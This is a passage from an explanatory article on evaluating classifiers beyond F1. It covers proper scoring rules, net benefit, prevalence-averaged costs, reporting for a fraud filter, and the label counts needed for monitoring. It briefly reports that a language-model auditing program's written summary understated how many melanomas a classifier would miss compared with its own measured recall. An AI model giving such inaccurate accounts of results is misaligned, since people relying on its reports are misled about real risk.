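A model can have only slightly more net benefit than a simple policy. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an F1 of 0.82, has a net benefit of 0.443 at its 10% threshold. Giving every woman in the study advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428, because nearly half of them had malignant tumours. The model's gain is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any additional cancers.

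A threshold derived from the relative harms of false positives and false negatives is right only if the model's probabilities are right. In the ADNEX study, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues found that a threshold of 6% therefore minimized the harm from errors, although the relative harms they assumed imply a threshold of 10%.

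### Scores for the probabilities themselves

A scoring rule is proper if a model can't get a better average score by giving anything other than the correct probabilities. The two best-known proper rules are

- **Brier score:** the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise.
- **Log loss:** the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened).

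Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If a payment has a 30% chance of being fraud, its expected Brier score is 0.21 when the filter outputs 30% and 0.25 when it outputs 10%. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A fraud that the filter rated at 1% adds 0.98 to the total Brier score and 4.6 to the total log loss. If the filter rated it at 0.01%, it would add 1.00 to the Brier total and 9.2 to the log loss total.

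F1 isn't proper at the thresholds doctors normally use. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients, all the strictly proper scores improved, but F1 and nearly all the other summary scores based on the confusion matrix got worse. F1 was also the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that was improper and didn't clearly measure either statistical performance or the value of decisions. The published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting the AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

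*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that proper scores are also a kind of average cost. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the bank flags payments with a fraud probability of at least c. It then misses a fraud rated at 30% whenever c is above 0.3. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, this fraud costs (1 − 0.3)²/2, which is half its Brier score. Log loss averages costs in a similar way but gives more weight to extreme values of c.

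But many of these cost ratios are ones nobody would accept, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range. They move any probability outside the range to the nearest end, compute the score, and subtract the score a perfect model would get.

They tested this on four models that predict breast cancer risk. Experts disagree about whether preventive treatment becomes worthwhile at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which they had trained to focus on the 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others), but its score between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% better than theirs. Choosing by the ordinary score would therefore have meant rejecting the best model for the decision doctors face.

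### Averaging over plausible prevalences

Costs also depend on how common fraud is. The table shows the expected cost per 10,000 payments if each filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

| Prevalence | Original | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420 | 355 | 485 |
| 5% | 1,211 | 1,553 | 869 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 3,050 | 1,350 |
| 20% | 4,178 | 6,044 | 2,311 |

The aggressive filter is the cheapest if more than about 1.6% of payments are fraudulent. A bank that expects between 5% and 20% fraud can therefore choose it without a more exact forecast.

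*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score for medical models. Doctors choose one cost ratio and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and the score is the average net benefit over that range. It counts correct negatives instead of subtracting false positives, which puts it on a scale closer to accuracy. The average weights prevalence evenly on a log-odds scale, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

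Unlike the table, the method also adjusts the model's probabilities for each prevalence. If a patient has a 30% risk when prevalence is 10%, the same symptoms imply a 49% risk when prevalence is 20%. The adjustment assumes label shift. The method could also average over cost ratios, but the formulas would become much harder to compute and interpret.

The researchers applied the method to predictions of death in intensive care. Accuracy and AUC were both higher for African American patients than for white patients. At equal death rates, however, the model did worse for African American patients, which the difference in death rates had hidden. It ranked them well by risk but gave them less accurate probabilities.

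But this result came from a small public subset of the data, and the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. In the full dataset, the model was about equally good for both groups. The example illustrates what the score can separate, but it isn't evidence of a real disparity. The study also didn't test whether the score predicts how well a model works after a real shift.

### A report on the fraud filter

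A useful report on a classifier can follow these steps:

1. Give recall and the false positive rate separately, with intervals.
2. Give the prevalence in the data.
3. Repeat the first two steps for each source or group, and give recall for attacked inputs.
4. Give the downstream error in its own units.
5. Label a small random sample of new inputs regularly and update the report.

The table applies steps 1, 2 and 4 to the earlier example in which fraud doubles and recall falls. By this point, all the labels have arrived.

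| | Test set | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 2.2% (1.9–2.5%) | 2.2% (1.9–2.5%) |
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| Error of the fraud count | 0 | −370 |
| Expected cost, in false alarms | 2,200 | 5,658 |

F1 is the same in both columns, but the cost has more than doubled. If recall had stayed at 0.80 while fraud doubled, the cost would have been 4,178. So 1,978 of the increase comes from the extra fraud. The other 1,480 comes from the filter catching a smaller share of fraud, and only this part is a reason to repair the filter.

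For step 3, the earlier examples gave a recall of 0.20 for students and 0.40 for disguised frauds. A developer can also alter stored inputs to imitate conditions the test set lacks. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built a program that uses a language model to do this. The program asks where a medical image classifier will be used, then chooses suitable metrics and alterations.

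For a melanoma classifier for smartphone photographs, the program selected recall and calibration as the measures. Modest changes in brightness lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the program's written summary, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but a recall of 0.47 means it would miss more than half. A report should therefore always include the numbers as well as a written summary.

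### How many new labels?

Suppose the bank wants to notice if recall falls from 0.80 to 0.75. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of frauds it needs in its sample is

[(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 418.

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If 10% of payments are fraudulent, the bank has to label about 4,200 randomly chosen payments, which takes 12 weeks at 50 a day. If only 1% were fraudulent, it would need about 42,000 labels. Detecting a ten-point fall when 10% are fraudulent takes only about 1,100.

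This calculation treats the old recall of 0.80 as exact. If that recall was measured on a test set with 1,000 frauds, the bank needs nearly 7,000 new labels. Van Calster and colleagues mention older advice to have at least 100 to 200 positive cases. With 100 frauds, the interval for a recall of 0.80 runs from about 0.72 to 0.88, which is too wide to reveal a five-point fall.

A bank can learn more from each label by checking more of the payments that its filter is likely to get wrong and correcting for the uneven sampling with inverse-propensity weighting. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use this approach and also divide the data into groups, sampling from each in proportion to its size. They tested how accurately several sampling methods estimate a classifier's overall error rate. The table gives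 each method's efficiency relative to simple random sampling, so 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

| Data | Labels | Likely errors first | Groups and likely errors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

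On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, the combined method reached 8.97 with 100 labels. The gains vary a lot, and the simpler method did better on two of the datasets in the table. These figures are for the error rate, so the gains for recall could differ.

Adversaries are a particular problem for this kind of sampling. If the filter passes hostile payments with high confidence, they are rated as unlikely errors and the bank will rarely check them. The estimate is still right on average, but it can vary widely from sample to sample because each hostile payment that is drawn counts as many payments. It therefore makes sense to choose at least part of the sample uniformly at random.

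Repairing a classifier may take fewer labels than measuring it precisely. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a system that responds to alarms about a safety classifier by collecting labels and adjusting it. In 87 of 100 test episodes, the repaired classifier eventually passed the acceptance check. Seven of these needed 1,500 to 3,600 labels, more than the system's limit of 1,200, and the other 13 episodes never passed with any number of labels. Using more than 300 labels usually made no difference to recall. But a check on 300 labels can depend on very few cases, and in one test a repaired classifier failed by a single unsafe item.

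### Objections to downstream measures

Downstream measures are specific to one use. An expected cost of 2,200 means little to a bank with different customers or costs. Anyone can compare F1 scores, but F1 has a built-in cost ratio that may not suit the other bank either. If a report gives recall, the false positive rate and the prevalence, other banks can calculate the cost for their own circumstances, which they can't do from F1 alone.

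Some of these measures are slow or expensive, like the driving tests described earlier that took three days per detector, so it makes sense to run them only before major releases and use quicker, cheaper scores in between. Expected cost and the count error should still be reported every time, because they come from the same confusion matrix as F1 and take seconds to calculate.

A downstream error can also have causes other than the classifier. A car may leave its lane because of its controller, and a fraud total may be wrong because of an accounting mistake. To separate the causes, developers can run the later stages with the true labels in place of the classifier's output, and any error that remains did not come from the classifier. They still need recall and similar scores to find out what went wrong inside the classifier.

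Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, in which a prediction model keeps good discrimination and calibration after deployment but decisions based on it make patients worse off. For example, a model might predict that certain patients will do badly, leading doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, so the predictions look accurate. No score that compares predictions with outcomes can reveal this harm, so researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without the model. Expected cost has the same limitation if the bank calculates it from outcomes that its own decisions have changed.

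People can manipulate any measure once it becomes a target. If 1,000 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a filter that flags 1,000 at random will have a count error of zero but catch only 100 frauds on average. Its F1 would be 0.10, which is a good reason to report both measures. Developers can manipulate expected cost by choosing the cost ratio that favours their model after seeing the results. In the opioid study, this could have given any of the three models the lowest expected cost. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation plan in advance to prevent such "performance hacking".

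F1 is still useful for comparing models on the same test set, where the prevalence is fixed. If one model has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another, it always has a higher F1 and a lower expected cost. If it has fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse, F1 gives a reasonable first ranking when the real cost ratio is close to (2 − F1)/F1. Developers can calculate that ratio and ask whoever will use the classifier whether it is about right.
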